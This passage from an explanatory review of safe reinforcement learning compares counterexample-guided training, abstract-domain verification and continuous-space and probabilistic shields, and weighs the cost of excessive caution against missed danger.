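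The table shows violation rates during learning, calculated from the safety rates that Ji and Filieri report.

| Task | Tolerated rate | Standard learning | With counterexamples | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 20% | 70.1% | 42.8% | 39% |
| Frozen lake | 35% | 66.1% | 55.7% | 16% |
| Continuous grid | 20% | 45.2% | 31.3% | 31% |
| Mars rover | 20% | 31.9% | 22.5% | 29% |

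The violation rate falls by 29 per cent on average. The 40.3 per cent in the paper's abstract is the average relative increase in the safety rate. All four violation rates are still above the tolerated level. Reward was higher than with standard learning on three tasks and fell from 0.95 to 0.86 on the Mars rover task.

### Training on interval cells

A cell is easier to analyse if the agent takes the same action everywhere in it. GenSafe's policy can take different actions within a cell. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the policy network only the bounds of the current cell, so the network chooses one action for the whole cell. For example, a car at position 0.19 with a velocity of 0.01 might be in the cell with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, and the network would receive only those four bounds.

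After training, a program checks the policy by computing the range of positions and velocities that can follow from each cell. If the position could end up between 0.11 and 0.39 and the velocity between 0.015 and 0.025, this range overlaps four cells, and the program treats all four as possible successors. Jin and colleagues prove that the program never misses a real successor. If the model of the dynamics is correct, the method can overestimate the danger but, unlike sampling, cannot underestimate it.

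They report rewards similar to those of ordinary training on four control tasks. Smaller cells improved the reward on two of them, a car climbing a hill and the cart-pole, but made no difference for a swinging pendulum. The program needed 2 seconds and about 1,100 cells to confirm that the pendulum stays within 90 degrees of upright, but only for starting angles and angular velocities between 0 and 0.01. Confirming that the car reaches the top took 19 minutes and 1.3 million cells.

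The program stopped at a limit of 10 million cells after more than four hours on the cart-pole and about six hours on a line of four cars. Jin and colleagues list both as verified on part of the state space, but a violation could still lie in the cells that the program did not reach. The program also failed to confirm one property of the pendulum's motion, which they attribute to successor states that the real pendulum cannot reach.

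### Shields without a grid

Koenighofer and colleagues report that current shielding methods can handle billions of states. A grid with ten intervals per dimension reaches a billion cells at nine dimensions. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limit by stating safety rules directly in terms of sensor readings and actions. For a robot that steers by lidar, one rule keeps each forward movement shorter than the distance to any obstacle in its path. Another forbids a right turn if any reading is below a threshold calculated from the robot's shape and its largest turn.

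Several rules together may leave the robot with no permitted action, so before deployment a solver checks that for every possible combination of readings and recent actions, at least one action satisfies all the rules. This property is called realizability. If the robot later proposes a forbidden action, the shield replaces it with the closest permitted one.

Testing alone can miss a conflict between rules. To stop the robot from going back and forth, Kim, Corsi and colleagues added a rule against repeating recent actions in the same place. They divided positions and actions into cells only for this rule. With one setting of the rule, the robot always had a permitted action in 500 test episodes, but the solver found that it could still be left with none.

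The shield cut the collision rates of four trained agents from 1–4 per cent to zero. It also cut the rate from 78 per cent to zero for an agent that could not use its lidar readings, but with the rule against repetition that agent's rate was about 1 per cent. Kim, Corsi and colleagues explain that the lidar beams missed some obstacles and that more beams would prevent these collisions. A guarantee over all possible readings does not protect the robot from an obstacle that produces no reading. They also list the time needed to compute a safe replacement action as an open problem.

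### Excessive caution and missed danger

Whether to block an action depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, H the loss if the shield allows a harmful action, and B the loss if it blocks a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected loss if

p H > (1 − p) B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H)

If harm is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, the shield should block actions with a risk of harm above 1 per cent. A worst-case shield blocks any action with a risk above zero, which makes sense only if preventing harm justifies any amount of lost progress.

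Excessive caution can reduce an agent's performance. When Kim, Corsi and colleagues applied only the collision rules to the agent without lidar readings, it reached its goal in 40 per cent of episodes and ran out of time in the rest. Adding the rule against repetition and choosing better replacement actions raised its success rate to 69 per cent. In the satellite task, the shield on the original grid lowered the average return from 1.12 to 0.79, while the shield on the transformed grid raised it to 1.50. Both shields are meant to prevent the same collisions, so much of the difference probably comes from harmless actions that the first one blocks. In their 2023 study, Brorholt and colleagues found that agents performed better when they trained with the shield than when they received it only after training.

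Excessive caution is usually easier to detect than missed danger. An overly cautious robot keeps running out of time in its first tests, but a missing successor may have no effect until the robot reaches the part of the cell that leads to it. A designer who loosens a shield until the robot performs well may therefore introduce dangers that the same tests do not reveal.

Probabilistic shields accept a small risk by design. Koenighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone that wind could push into buildings. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour and lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk of a crash within 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and got a higher reward than with the strict shield or no shield. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*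 (Goodall, 2024) also offers probabilistic guarantees, for continuous states and actions, and tests the method on the benchmark that preceded Safety-Gymnasium.

The risk limit in the drone's shield applies to each decision separately, on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. If the limit is 10 per cent, the shield always allows an action with a 10 per cent chance of causing harm, and an agent that takes it four times has a 34 per cent chance of causing harm. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A shield that counted earlier risks would avoid it, but would be harder to compute and would restrict the agent for risks that had already passed without harm.
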